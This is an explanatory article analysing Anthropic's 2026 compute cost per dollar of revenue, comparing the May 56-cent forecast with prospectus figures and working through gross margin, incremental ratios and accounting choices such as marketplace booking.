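# Anthropic's compute cost per dollar of revenue in 2026: the 56-cent projection and what followed

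## What does "56 cents of compute per dollar of revenue" mean, and where did the number come from?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops and sells the Claude family of AI models. Developers and businesses that build Claude into their own software pay according to usage, which is measured in tokens. A token is a unit of text, roughly a word fragment, and Anthropic bills most of its usage-based sales by the token, according to Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. People who use Claude directly can pay for a subscription, such as the Pro or Max plan, and employers buy access for their staff. According to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, 11,900 customers each bring in more than $100,000 a year, while the average user of the company plan Claude Enterprise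 who does not write code brings in less than $75 a month. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer Claude to their own customers.

According to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), the company's largest expense is compute, meaning the rented or leased chips, servers and data centres on which it trains and runs its models. An ordinary software firm spends almost nothing to let one more customer use its program, but every request to Claude takes additional time on specialised chips. Anthropic also needs large numbers of chips to build a new model before it can sell it. Quartz reported in May 2026 that Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for access to two data-centre clusters, the first of which holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity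 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, so it commits to most of a quarter's bill long before it knows what it will sell in that quarter.

### The ratio on an invented income statement

The compute ratio is the computing bill divided by revenue for the same period, expressed in cents per dollar. The bill covers training and serving. Training means using compute to build or improve a model; together with experiments, it makes up most of a model developer's research computing. Serving, also called inference, means running a finished model to answer users' requests.

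These costs appear in different parts of a company's accounts. An income statement starts with revenue, the amount earned from customers during the period, and subtracts costs in stages. The statement below is an invented example for a small model developer with $100 of revenue. Its main lines follow the order in a guide for small businesses by staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator.

| Line | Amount |
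|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 |
| Cost of revenue: compute for serving | −$31 |
| Cost of revenue: customer support, payment fees | −$9 |
| **Gross profit** | **$60** |
| Research: compute for training and experiments | −$25 |
| Research: salaries | −$17 |
| Sales and administration | −$13 |
| **Operating income** | **$5** |

Cost of revenue is the direct cost of delivering what customers paid for, here $40. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting that cost, here 60%. Subtracting research, sales and administration costs as well leaves operating income, which is called operating profit when it is positive. Net income is what remains after also accounting for interest, taxes and changes in the value of financing instruments. Gerut (2026) stressed in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings*, when writing about Anthropic's forecast, that an operating profit is not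 the same as net income.

Compute doesn't have its own line on the income statement. Serving compute is part of cost of revenue, and training compute is part of research. Together they come to $56 ($31 + $25) per $100 of revenue, or 56 cents per dollar.

Of the other 44 cents, this company spends 39 on salaries, support and sales and keeps 5 as operating income. The ratio also doesn't determine gross margin, which depends on how compute spending is split between serving and training. If the company had spent $20 on serving and $36 on training, its ratio would still be 56 cents and its operating income still $5, but its cost of revenue would fall to $29 and its gross margin would rise to 71%.

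In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its planned share sale, Anthropic reports the inverse of this ratio, revenue divided by compute and infrastructure expense, and calls it "compute efficiency". A ratio of 56 cents corresponds to a compute efficiency of about 1.79. A higher compute efficiency is better because it means less compute expense per dollar of revenue.

The ratio can change because compute costs change, revenue changes, or both. It falls if chips get cheaper to use or the company does less training. It also falls if the company raises its prices or finds more customers for capacity it already pays for. The figure alone doesn't show which of these happened.

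### The figures of May 2026

On 20 May 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported financial projections that Anthropic had shared with investors during a funding round. PYMNTS's *Anthropic On Track for First Operating Profit as Revenue Surges* gives the fullest open account of them. Anthropic had spent 71 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter, and expected to spend 56 cents in the second, which would end on 30 June. It also projected that second-quarter revenue would reach $10.9 billion, up from $4.8 billion the quarter before, and that it would make its first operating profit, $559 million.

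More than one outlet reported the revenue and profit figures. Quartz noted that Reuters got the profit figure from a person familiar with the matter, and Curry (2026), in *Anthropic Reportedly Reaches Profitability as Claude Wins Over Businesses*, says the Financial Times reported both figures. The 56-cent figure is less well sourced. Quartz credits it to the Journal, and Curry's summary of the Financial Times report contains no compute ratio.

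The 56 cents was a forecast for one quarter, which still had almost six weeks to run, and not a figure for all of 2026. Some retellings presented the forecast as a result. The summary at the top of The Decoder's *Anthropic is about to become the first profitable AI lab* says Anthropic has already cut its compute costs to 56 cents, although the article itself correctly gives the figure as an expectation. Curry wrote that the projected sales had "resulted in" the profit. The quarter's actual figure was 48 cents, based on the compute efficiency of 2.08 that Tully takes from the prospectus. The third quarter's was about 58 cents, based on the 1.72 that Sacra gives.

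Multiplying each ratio by its revenue recovers the computing bill in dollars.

| | First quarter | Second quarter (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.8 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Compute ratio | 71 cents | 56 cents |
| Implied compute | about $3.4 billion | about $6.1 billion |
| Left for all other costs and profit | about $1.4 billion | about $4.8 billion |

The forecast therefore implied that Anthropic's compute bill would rise by about $2.7 billion, or roughly 80%. The ratio would fall only because revenue was expected to grow faster, by about 127%. Anthropic expected each additional dollar of revenue to add about 44 cents to its compute costs, compared with an average of 71 cents per dollar in the first quarter. On these numbers, the ratio for the first half of the year would have been about 61 cents.

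Anthropic commits to most of its compute capacity well in advance, so a forecast of the ratio is largely a forecast of revenue. With the compute bill fixed at $6.1 billion, the ratio would be 68 cents if revenue were $9 billion and 51 cents if it were $12 billion.

Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry's finances, thought the sales forecast suspiciously exact for a quarter barely half over. In *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, he also pointed out how conveniently the numbers had leaked in the middle of a funding round. The timing is a fair reason for caution, but run-rate revenue, which is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year, provides a rough check on the forecast. Anthropic claimed a run rate of $30 billion on 6 April, according to Zitron's own list, and Gerut puts it at $47 billion by the middle of May. A quarter with $10.9 billion of revenue needs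 an average run rate of $43.6 billion. If the claimed run rates were about right, Anthropic was already selling faster than that when the Journal's story appeared, and sales in the remaining weeks only had to make up for a slower April.

Zitron also doubted the starting point. In March, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, declared under oath that the company's revenue to date exceeded $5 billion, which sounded far too low for a company that then reported $4.8 billion for a single quarter. The prospectus largely resolves this objection. It contains audited revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025, as Strauss and O'Reilly report, so Rao's statement was true, but the actual total was well above $5 billion. Fortune (2026) described later investor documents that put first-quarter revenue at $4.73 billion.

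### What outsiders could not check

The Journal warned, in a passage Zitron quotes, that Anthropic's accounting methods were unclear because Anthropic, as a private company, does not yet have to follow the reporting rules for public ones. Accounting methods can change the compute ratio as well as the profit, even when the underlying business is the same. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud marketplace, the marketplace keeps $20, and the compute costs $56. If Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and the marketplace's cut as a cost, its compute ratio is 56 cents. If it books only the $80 it receives, the ratio is 70 cents.

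Zitron also guessed that Anthropic might be counting a large customer's prepayment for a year of tokens as revenue at once, before it had spent the compute to deliver them. Under standard accounting, a company can record that revenue only as it provides the service. Zitron had no evidence that Anthropic was breaking this rule, but in May nobody outside the company could confirm that it was following it.

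The reports also did not divide the 56 cents between training and serving. The fall from 71 cents could mean that Anthropic had found cheaper ways to answer requests. It could equally mean that training had grown more slowly than sales or, as Zitron also guessed, that the company had moved chips from training to serving to keep up with demand. The difference would matter to an investor because cheaper serving raises the margin on every sale, whereas a pause in training may only postpone a cost.

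PYMNTS reported that the projected operating profit included the cost of training models but excluded stock-based pay (shares and similar awards given to employees). The $559 million was therefore closer to what Anthropic's later documents call adjusted operating income, which leaves out stock-based pay and certain non-cash charges, than to operating income in the strict sense. PYMNTS did not specify whether the 56 cents also covered training, but it very probably did, because the ratio in the prospectus, which Sacra notes includes spending beyond serving customers, matches the May figure for the first quarter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that total for the first half of the year. Subtracting the $5.6 billion that Tully reports for the second quarter leaves roughly $3.35 billion for the first, or 71 cents per dollar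 of revenue.

Zitron's most concrete complaint concerned the SpaceX contract, which reduced Anthropic's fee in May and June while the new capacity was coming online. Both months fall in the quarter for which Anthropic projected a profit. He concluded that the profit came from accounting and that nothing in the business had improved. The size of the discount was not public, but it could not exceed $2.5 billion, the full price for two months. Adding that whole amount back would raise the forecast ratio from 56 cents to 79. If Anthropic paid half price, the adjusted ratio would be about 67 cents.

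Both figures probably overstate the effect, because Zitron treats the whole reduction as a favour. Some of it may have reflected a smaller amount of compute, since a customer whose chips are still arriving would expect to pay less. His case about the profit is stronger, because a discount of $559 million, less than a quarter of the full two-month fee, would account for the entire profit. The contract does not show that the 56-cent figure was false, but it was a good reason not to assume the figure would still hold in July, when the full fee would begin.

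Anthropic cautioned investors that it might not stay profitable for the full year because it planned to spend more on computing infrastructure, PYMNTS reported. The previous summer, it had told them not to expect a full-year profit before 2028. Engadget's *Anthropic is reportedly about to have its first profitable quarter* turned the new warning into an expectation that the following quarters would not be profitable. The Journal, as Zitron quotes it, wrote only that the company "might not remain profitable for the full year".

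## What did the ratio turn out to be?

Anthropic's compute cost per dollar of revenue was 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, 8 cents below the May forecast, and rose to 58 cents in the third quarter. Both figures come from the company's filing with the SEC. The version of 26 October covered results up to 30 June, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the amendment's interim statements are unaudited.

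### Revenue and compute since the start of 2025

Most of the dollar amounts in this table come from the filing, as reported in Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research profile of the company. The rest are calculated from those figures, and the last column shows which ones.

| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure expense ($ billion) | Cents per dollar | Compute efficiency | Status of the dollar figures |
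|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | 2.545 | 4.381 | 172 | 0.58 | Unaudited |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 2.040 | about 2.96 | 145 | 0.69 | Revenue by subtraction, expense from efficiency |
| All of 2025 | 4.585 | about 7.3 | 160 | 0.63 | Revenue audited, expense rounded |
| First quarter 2026 | 4.731 | about 3.39 | 72 | 1.40 | Unaudited, expense by subtraction |
| Second quarter 2026 | 11.555 | about 5.56 | 48 | 2.08 | Unaudited, expense from efficiency |
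| Third quarter 2026 | 16.956 | 9.863 | 58 | 1.72 | Unaudited |
| January–September 2026 | 33.242 | 18.808 | 57 | 1.77 | Unaudited |

The efficiencies of 0.69, 2.08 and 1.72 are Anthropic's own. The other efficiencies, and all the figures in cents, are calculations from the same data.

The least reliable number in the table is the $7.3 billion compute bill for 2025, which comes from a blog post, TradeIdea's *The Compute Trap Behind AI Growth* (2026). As a rough check, subtracting revenue for the first nine months from the full-year total leaves $2.040 billion for the fourth quarter. At an efficiency of 0.69, that revenue implies about $2.96 billion of compute. Adding the $4.381 billion for the first nine months gives $7.34 billion for the year.

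Sacra gives revenue and compute expense for the first nine months of both years, so the ratios can be calculated directly. Revenue rose to 13 times its level a year earlier and compute expense to 4.3 times, which lowered compute expense per dollar of revenue from 172 cents to 57. The similarity to Anthropic's May forecast of 56 cents is a coincidence, because that forecast covered only the second quarter, while the nine-month figure combines one quarter well below 56 cents with two above it.

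### Reading compute efficiency

An efficiency of 1 means that revenue equals the computing bill. Below 1, the company loses money even before paying salaries. Anthropic was still below 1 at the end of 2025, when it spent $1.45 on compute for every dollar it earned. By the first quarter of 2026, its efficiency was about 1.40, which left roughly 28 cents of each dollar for other expenses.

Tully misstates the fourth-quarter figure in words. He writes that Anthropic collected 67 cents in sales for every dollar of infrastructure costs, but gives the efficiency as 0.69, or 69 cents, in the same sentence. The dollar amounts support 0.69, because at 0.67 the bill for 2025 would have been about $7.4 billion instead of $7.3 billion.

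The slip is small, but the phrasing could lead to a bigger mistake. Tully's 67 cents is revenue per dollar of compute, whereas the 71 cents that Anthropic gave investors for the first quarter of 2026 is compute per dollar of revenue. Compute per dollar of revenue halved over the winter, from 145 cents to 72, but a reader who compared Tully's figure with Anthropic's would conclude that it had risen slightly.

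Equal gains in compute efficiency do not save equal amounts of money. Efficiency rose by about 0.7 between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, which saved Anthropic 73 cents per dollar of revenue. It rose by about 0.7 again in the second quarter but saved only 24 cents. The two gains look the same on a chart of efficiency, although the first saved three times as much per dollar of revenue. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) describes the chart in the filing, which shows efficiency falling by 0.36 to 1.72 in the third quarter. That decline added 10 cents to the compute cost of each dollar of revenue.

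### The first quarter and the 71 cents told to investors

Subtraction using Tully's rounded figure for second-quarter compute gave 71 cents per dollar of revenue for the first quarter, the same figure investors heard in May. A more exact calculation gives almost the same result.

Subtracting the third quarter from Sacra's nine-month total gives compute expense of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, the same amount EconoTimes reported from the October filing. Second-quarter revenue was $11.555 billion, or 2.08 times compute expense, which implies compute of about $5.56 billion. That leaves $3.39 billion for the first quarter, or 72 cents per dollar of revenue. Because 2.08 is rounded, the first-quarter ratio could be anywhere between about 71.4 and 71.9 cents.

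The remaining gap of less than a cent probably comes from a difference in the revenue figures. The May reports put first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion, and the filing puts it at $4.731 billion. Dividing $3.39 billion by the May figure gives 70.6 cents, which rounds to the 71 cents investors heard.

The May ratio and the filing therefore appear to measure nearly the same thing. Their definitions could still differ slightly, since the match covers only one quarter, but a difference of more than about $50 million in that quarter would probably show in the figures.

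### How the second quarter beat the forecast

Since the two sets of figures are comparable, the forecast can be compared directly with the result.

| Second quarter 2026 | Forecast in May | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.9 billion | $11.555 billion | about $0.65 billion higher |
| Compute expense | about $6.1 billion | about $5.56 billion | about $0.55 billion lower |
| Compute ratio | 56 cents | 48 cents | 8 cents lower |

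Anthropic's revenue was higher than forecast, and its compute expense was lower. The higher revenue alone would have lowered the ratio from 56 cents to about 53, and the lower compute expense alone would have lowered it to about 51. The compute saving therefore had a somewhat larger effect on the ratio, even though it was smaller in dollars than the extra revenue.

Compute spending came in 9% below the forecast, while revenue came in only 6% above it. This is somewhat surprising, because advance contracts should make the computing bill easier to predict than sales. But Anthropic doesn't fix the whole bill in advance. Dina reports that in the third quarter it bought about half of its compute under short-term commitments. If it also relied on such purchases in the second quarter, it may have needed fewer of them than it expected. New capacity may also have come online later than planned, or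 Anthropic may have given investors a deliberately cautious estimate. Quarterly totals aren't detailed enough to show which of these explanations is right.

The result weakens Zitron's suspicions about the sales forecast. If Anthropic had inflated the forecast to impress investors, revenue would more likely have fallen short. The reported result is unaudited and comes from Anthropic itself, but it now appears in a document filed with a securities regulator, where a false figure carries legal risk.

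Press reports of Anthropic's revenue have also been fairly accurate. The $4.8 billion they reported for the first quarter was about 1.5% too high. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) cites media reports of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, published before the official figure. The official figure, in the amendment, was $16.956 billion, about 1% higher.

### The cost of each added dollar

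The compute ratio is an average over all of a quarter's revenue. Most of that revenue may come from business that the company already had, so the average is slow to register a change in what growth costs. The incremental ratio isolates the change. It is the increase in compute expense from one quarter to the next divided by the increase in revenue:

incremental ratio = (compute this quarter − compute last quarter) ÷ (revenue this quarter − revenue last quarter)

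| Change between quarters | Added revenue | Added compute | Compute per added dollar | Compute ratio in the later quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2025 to first quarter 2026 | $2.69 billion | about $0.43 billion | 16 cents | 72 cents |
| First to second quarter 2026 | $6.82 billion | about $2.17 billion | 32 cents | 48 cents |
| Second to third quarter 2026 | $5.40 billion | about $4.31 billion | 80 cents | 58 cents |

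These incremental figures are calculations from the quarterly series. Rounding in Anthropic's efficiency figures could move the first by about a cent either way and the other two by less.

The average ratio improved in both of the first two periods and worsened only in the third quarter. But the incremental ratio, the compute cost of each added dollar of revenue, doubled from the first quarter to the second, while the average fell from 72 cents to 48.

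Both can be true because the new average combines the old average and the incremental ratio, weighted by revenue. The previous quarter's revenue equaled 41% of the second quarter's, and the other 59% was growth. Taking 41% of 72 cents and 59% of 32 cents gives 48 cents. The average falls whenever added revenue costs less per dollar than the existing average, even if the cost per added dollar is rising.

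In the third quarter, the compute cost of an added dollar of revenue rose by 48 cents to 80 cents. This was above the average ratio, so the average turned upward, from 48 cents to 58 cents (68% of 48 cents plus 32% of 80 cents). The 10-cent rise in the average therefore understates how sharply conditions had changed.

The added compute expense per added dollar of revenue jumped from 32 cents to 80 because revenue rose by less than in the second quarter and compute expense rose by more. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. The increase in compute expense roughly doubled. If revenue had grown by the same $6.82 billion as in the second quarter, the ratio would still have been 63 cents, so most of the jump came from compute expense. Anthropic mainly blames expensive short-term compute for the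 pressure on its margins.

The incremental ratio is noisier than the average and easy to read too much into. It doesn't measure what it costs to serve one more customer, because the added compute includes training and the added revenue reflects any change in prices. Capacity also arrives in large blocks. A data centre that opens in September adds to the third quarter's expense, but much of the revenue it makes possible may arrive in the fourth. The 80 cents in the summer is unlikely to be a normal level, and so is the 16 cents in the first quarter, when revenue grew by 132% on only 15% more compute expense. No company that depends on rented chips could keep that up for long.

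The incremental ratio gives a simple test for Anthropic's next results. Anthropic has been listed since November, when it raised a record $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and must now report every quarter. If revenue keeps growing, the overall ratio will fall in the fourth quarter only if the incremental ratio, the added compute cost per added dollar of revenue, is below 58 cents. If revenue grows by another $5.4 billion, an incremental ratio of 80 cents would raise the overall ratio to about 63 cents, and one of 32 cents would lower it to about 52.

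## What does the ratio say about gross margin?

The compute ratio includes training compute, which gross margin excludes, so a ratio of 56 cents does not imply a gross margin of 44%. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 55 cents on compute per dollar of revenue and still had a gross margin of about 85%.

### The 44% estimate

In June 2026, while Anthropic's prospectus was still confidential, the financial data company PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin. *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (Rolfes, 2026) subtracted the compute ratios reported in May from one dollar. The result was a gross margin of about 29% for the first quarter, based on compute of 71 cents, and 44% for the second quarter, based on the forecast of 56 cents. The report's chart divides each dollar of revenue into only two parts, compute and gross profit.

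This method makes two errors, which pull in opposite directions. It treats training as a cost of revenue, which makes the margin too low. It also leaves out costs of revenue other than compute, such as customer support and payment fees, which makes the margin too high. The correct relationship, with everything in cents per dollar of revenue, is:

gross margin = 100 − compute ratio + compute outside cost of revenue − other items inside cost of revenue

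For the invented company with $100 of revenue, $56 of compute (including $25 for training) and $9 of support and fees, gross margin is 100 − 56 + 25 − 9, or 60%. Rolfes's method would give 44%.

He had most of the information he needed to notice the problem. He wrote that Anthropic's cost of revenue would be the first hard data on inference costs, and he knew that the projected operating profit already accounted for training costs. But he had no separate figure for inference, so he used the only ratio available.

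Rolfes's number is still useful as a measure of what remains after Anthropic has paid for all of its compute, which might be called the margin after compute. He estimated that the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's May funding round required this margin to be 40% to 50%, and that investors would have to reprice the company if it fell below 40%. By his method, the actual margin was 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third. Using the reported 85% in his valuation instead would suggest that Anthropic had far exceeded the requirement, but that figure excludes the cost of training compute.

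Galileo Research (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis, which separated serving from training, estimated Anthropic's gross margin on inference at 38% when its run-rate revenue was $9 billion and at more than 70% when it reached $44 billion. This is a second-hand report of an outside estimate, so it deserves little weight by itself, but both the level and the direction fit the filing better than 44% does.

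### Splitting the first-half bill

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's cost of revenue was $2.4 billion in the first six months of 2026, up 135% from a year earlier. Revenue for the same period was $16.286 billion. Cost of revenue was therefore 14.7 cents per dollar of revenue, for a gross margin of 85.3%. Because the $2.4 billion is rounded, the margin could be between about 85.0% and 85.6%.

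The result agrees with the headline figure in Palazzolo's article in The Information, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Both rely on the same filing, however, so their agreement is better evidence that the filing was read correctly than that Anthropic's bookkeeping is accurate. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not passed judgment on the prospectus's accuracy.

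Total compute and infrastructure expense for the half-year was $8.945 billion, or 55 cents per dollar of revenue. If all of Anthropic's cost of revenue was compute, about 15 of those cents went to serving paying customers and about 40 to all other compute. The share for serving customers was smaller if cost of revenue also included support staff or payment fees.

The same calculation is possible for the first half of 2025. Cost of revenue has since risen by 135%, so it must have been about $1.02 billion in that half. Revenue was $1.16 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. Total compute cost was about twice revenue, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

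| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of revenue | about $1.0 billion (88 cents per dollar) | about $2.4 billion (15 cents per dollar) |
| All other compute | about $1.3 billion (112 cents per dollar) | about $6.5 billion (40 cents per dollar) |
| Total compute | about $2.3 billion (200 cents per dollar) | $8.9 billion (55 cents per dollar) |
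| Gross margin | about 12% | about 85% |

The two rows for other compute assume that all cost of revenue was compute. The 2025 figure is rougher because it is based on "about twice", so it could easily be off by 10 cents per dollar or more.

Total compute cost per dollar of revenue fell by about 145 cents over the year. Cost of revenue accounted for 73 cents of the fall and all other compute for about 72, so cheaper serving and slower growth in training each explain about half of it.

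Serving improved proportionally much more than other compute. Anthropic earned $1.14 of revenue per dollar of cost of revenue in the first half of 2025 and $6.79 a year later. It added about $15.1 billion of revenue and only $1.4 billion of cost of revenue, or 9 cents per added dollar of revenue. Spending on other compute grew about fivefold, while revenue grew fourteenfold.

Cost of revenue per dollar falls when tokens cost less to produce, but also when customers choose models with a higher profit margin or when more requests fill chips that Anthropic would have paid for anyway. A sixfold gain therefore does not mean that Anthropic can produce a token for a sixth of the cost.

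### The $9.7 billion for research

Herrera and Kahn also write that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on "computing and infrastructure costs" for research and development in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense, including compute for customers, was $8.945 billion. If that total is right, their description of the $9.7 billion must be wrong. Adding $9.7 billion to the $2.4 billion cost of revenue would give $12.1 billion, or 74 cents per dollar of revenue instead of 55.

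The $9.7 billion is much more likely to be the whole research and development line, including salaries and stock awards. We can check this against the rest of the accounts. Rijo reports an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, so operating expenses, including cost of revenue, must have totalled about $16.98 billion.

| First half of 2026 | Amount | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
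| Revenue | $16.29 billion | 100 cents |
| Cost of revenue | about $2.4 billion | 15 cents |
| Research and development, if $9.7 billion is the whole line | about $9.7 billion | 60 cents |
| Sales, administration and everything else, by subtraction | about $4.9 billion | 30 cents |
| Operating loss | $0.69 billion | 4 cents |

The remaining $4.9 billion is believable for a company that pays a large sales force and shares revenue with cloud marketplaces. On this reading, up to $6.5 billion of the research line was compute, and at least $3.2 billion went to researchers' pay and other costs. This doesn't prove that the label is wrong, but it gives a coherent income statement, while treating the full $9.7 billion as compute contradicts Anthropic's reported total.

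Anyone who used $9.7 billion as research compute when estimating the cost of a new model would overstate that compute by almost half, even if all of the $6.5 billion went to research.

### What belongs in cost of revenue

Herrera and Kahn describe cost of revenue as the cost of the tokens Anthropic serves to customers. That covers the simplest case, in which a business pays for Claude's answer to a request. Several other uses of the same chips are harder to classify.

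Free users are the most obvious example. Their requests occupy chips just as paid ones do. An accountant could treat the cost of that computing as part of delivering the service, or as a cost of finding new subscribers. The second choice would put it under sales and marketing, where it wouldn't affect gross margin. Operating income would be the same either way.

Anthropic's staff also use Claude heavily. Rolfes notes that the company merges more than 80% of its production code through Claude. Nobody pays Anthropic for those tokens, and engineers use many of them to build future models and products. It is therefore reasonable to leave this use out of cost of revenue, even though the chips are technically serving a finished model.

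Idle capacity is the hardest cost to allocate. As Zinner emphasises, Anthropic has to pay for much of its reserved compute whether or not it uses it. It also needs enough chips to serve customers at the busiest hour of the day, and some of those chips will be used less at night. If Anthropic lends them to researchers overnight and divides the bill by hours of use, part of the bill counts as research spending, even though the fleet is large mainly because of peak customer demand. A stricter method would count the spare hours as a cost of serving customers. Both methods are defensible, but the stricter one gives a lower gross margin.

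The effect of stricter rules depends on how much of the $6.5 billion in other compute they would move into cost of revenue. The shares in this table are assumptions chosen to show the range.

| Share of other compute moved | Cost of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.4 billion | 85% |
| 10% | $3.1 billion | 81% |
| 25% | $4.0 billion | 75% |
| 50% | $5.7 billion | 65% |
| All | $8.9 billion | 45% |

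The last row applies Rolfes's method to the half-year. This in effect assumes that Anthropic trained no models and ran no experiments, so the result is close to the lowest gross margin that any division of the compute bill could produce.

The reported margin is fairly robust to moderate accounting changes. Pushing it below 70% would require reclassifying about 38% of other compute, or $2.5 billion, as cost of revenue, which is more than Anthropic's reported total for that category. Free users and spare hours could plausibly cost several hundred million dollars in six months, and perhaps more, but it seems less likely that they cost more than all paying customers. A margin between 75% and 85% under strict rules seems a reasonable guess, although only a breakdown from Anthropic could confirm it.

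Earlier forecasts give some reason for caution about how gross margin is defined. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, published before the filing became public, describes internal projections in which gross margin would rise from roughly 50% to 77% by 2028. Anthropic has apparently passed the 2028 figure two years early. Serving costs may have fallen faster than Anthropic expected, the projections may have defined cost of revenue more broadly than the filing does, or both. The 50% starting figure probably dates from an earlier period. It cannot describe the first half of 2026 under any sensible allocation, because it would require a cost of revenue of about $8.1 billion and leave only about $0.8 billion of compute for all research.

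### Sales through cloud marketplaces

Anthropic could book its sales through cloud marketplaces, which make up more than 40% of its revenue, either gross or net. If a marketplace acts as Anthropic's sales agent, Anthropic books gross, counting the customer's full payment as revenue and the marketplace's share as an expense. If the marketplace is the seller and Anthropic is its supplier, Anthropic books net, counting only the amount it receives as revenue. The choice depends on who controls the service before the customer gets it, which accountants judge by factors such as who is responsible for making it work and who sets the price.

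Futurum expected the SEC to examine this classification closely. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic books these sales gross in the filing.

Gross booking always lowers the compute ratio, but its effect on gross margin depends on where Anthropic records the marketplaces' share. If exactly 40% of first-half revenue, or $6.5 billion, came through marketplaces and they kept 20% of it, their share would be $1.3 billion. The 20% is an assumption, not a reported rate.

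| Treatment of the assumed $1.3 billion | Revenue | Compute ratio | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross booking, share recorded under sales and marketing | $16.3 billion | 55 cents | 85% |
| Gross booking, share added to the $2.4 billion cost of revenue | $16.3 billion | 55 cents | 77% |
| Net booking, share subtracted from revenue | $15.0 billion | 60 cents | 84% |

Net booking would raise the compute ratio by about 5 cents but lower gross margin by only about 1 point. The compute ratio is more sensitive because the compute bill is much larger than cost of revenue. The operating loss would be $693 million in all three cases.

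The table assumes that the reported $2.4 billion excludes the marketplaces' share. If it includes that share, compute for paying customers would have cost at most about $1.1 billion, or 7 cents per dollar of revenue, and net booking would raise the gross margin to about 93%. That seems less likely, because marketplace fees would then make up more than half of cost of revenue, which Herrera and Kahn describe as the cost of serving tokens. The $4.9 billion for sales, administration and everything else is large enough to include these fees.

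If accountants counted both a quarter of other compute and the assumed $1.3 billion in marketplace fees as cost of revenue, gross margin would be about 67%. That is 18 points below the reported figure but still far above 44%.

### Does Anthropic serve its models at a loss?

Anthropic's total compute cost in 2026 was 55 cents per dollar of revenue, so customers would have covered the bill even if every chip had been serving them and none had been training a model. For Anthropic as a whole that year, this rebuts the frequent criticism that AI companies sell answers for less than they cost to produce, so that growth only increases their losses. Palazzolo presents the 85% margin as a reality check for such skeptics, but the rebuttal doesn't depend on that figure.

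The critics had a better case a year earlier, in the first half of 2025, when Anthropic's gross margin was about 12% and its gross profit only about $140 million. Moving about a ninth of its other compute costs into cost of revenue would have erased that profit. Whether Anthropic served its models at a small profit or a small loss therefore depended on how it accounted for free users and idle chips.

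Some customers can be unprofitable even when the average margin is high. Rolfes guessed that margins might be only 15% to 25% on high-volume customers who pay by usage, and above 60% on light subscribers. The filing makes the lower guess hard to defend. According to Sacra, customers who spent at least $100,000 brought in 74% of revenue in the year to September 2026. Even if everyone else had cost nothing to serve, the average margin on these large customers would have to be about 80% for the overall margin to reach 85%.

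Conversely, if the large customers had cost nothing to serve, the smaller ones, who brought in the other 26% of revenue, would need an average margin of about 43% to produce the overall margin. So neither customer group appears to lose money as a whole. These limits are rough because the customer figures cover twelve months and the margin covers six. An individual subscriber who pays a flat fee and runs Claude all day could still cost Anthropic more than the fee.

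The stronger objection to the 85% figure is that it is correct but less important than it looks, because an AI developer has to keep training new models or lose customers to competitors with better ones. Sacra reports that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them as new models come out. Rolfes estimates that a lead on performance tests has a half-life of six to twelve months. If Anthropic stopped training, it might keep an 85% gross margin for a while, but on shrinking sales. On this view, training is more like a recurring expense than a long-lived investment, so 45%, the margin after all compute, is the better measure of the business.

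This argument is largely right, but charging all current research compute against current revenue goes too far for a company growing this fast. Much of the work in the first half of 2026 was for models that Anthropic would sell later, to a larger market. Matching costs to the sales they support would mean comparing current revenue with earlier research spending. Anthropic spent about $1.3 billion on other compute in the first half of 2025, or 8 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. Subtracting those 8 cents from the gross margin of 85% leaves 77%.

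But the 77% figure also makes Anthropic look better than it should, because revenue grew fourteenfold and made the old research bill look tiny. If revenue had only doubled, a research bill of 112 cents per dollar of revenue would still have equaled 56 cents per dollar of the next year's revenue. As growth slows, the two calculations give closer results, and most of the advantage from charging old research costs to new sales disappears. How much of the 85% Anthropic can eventually keep depends on how much research it needs just to hold its position, and neither gross margin nor the compute ratio measures that.

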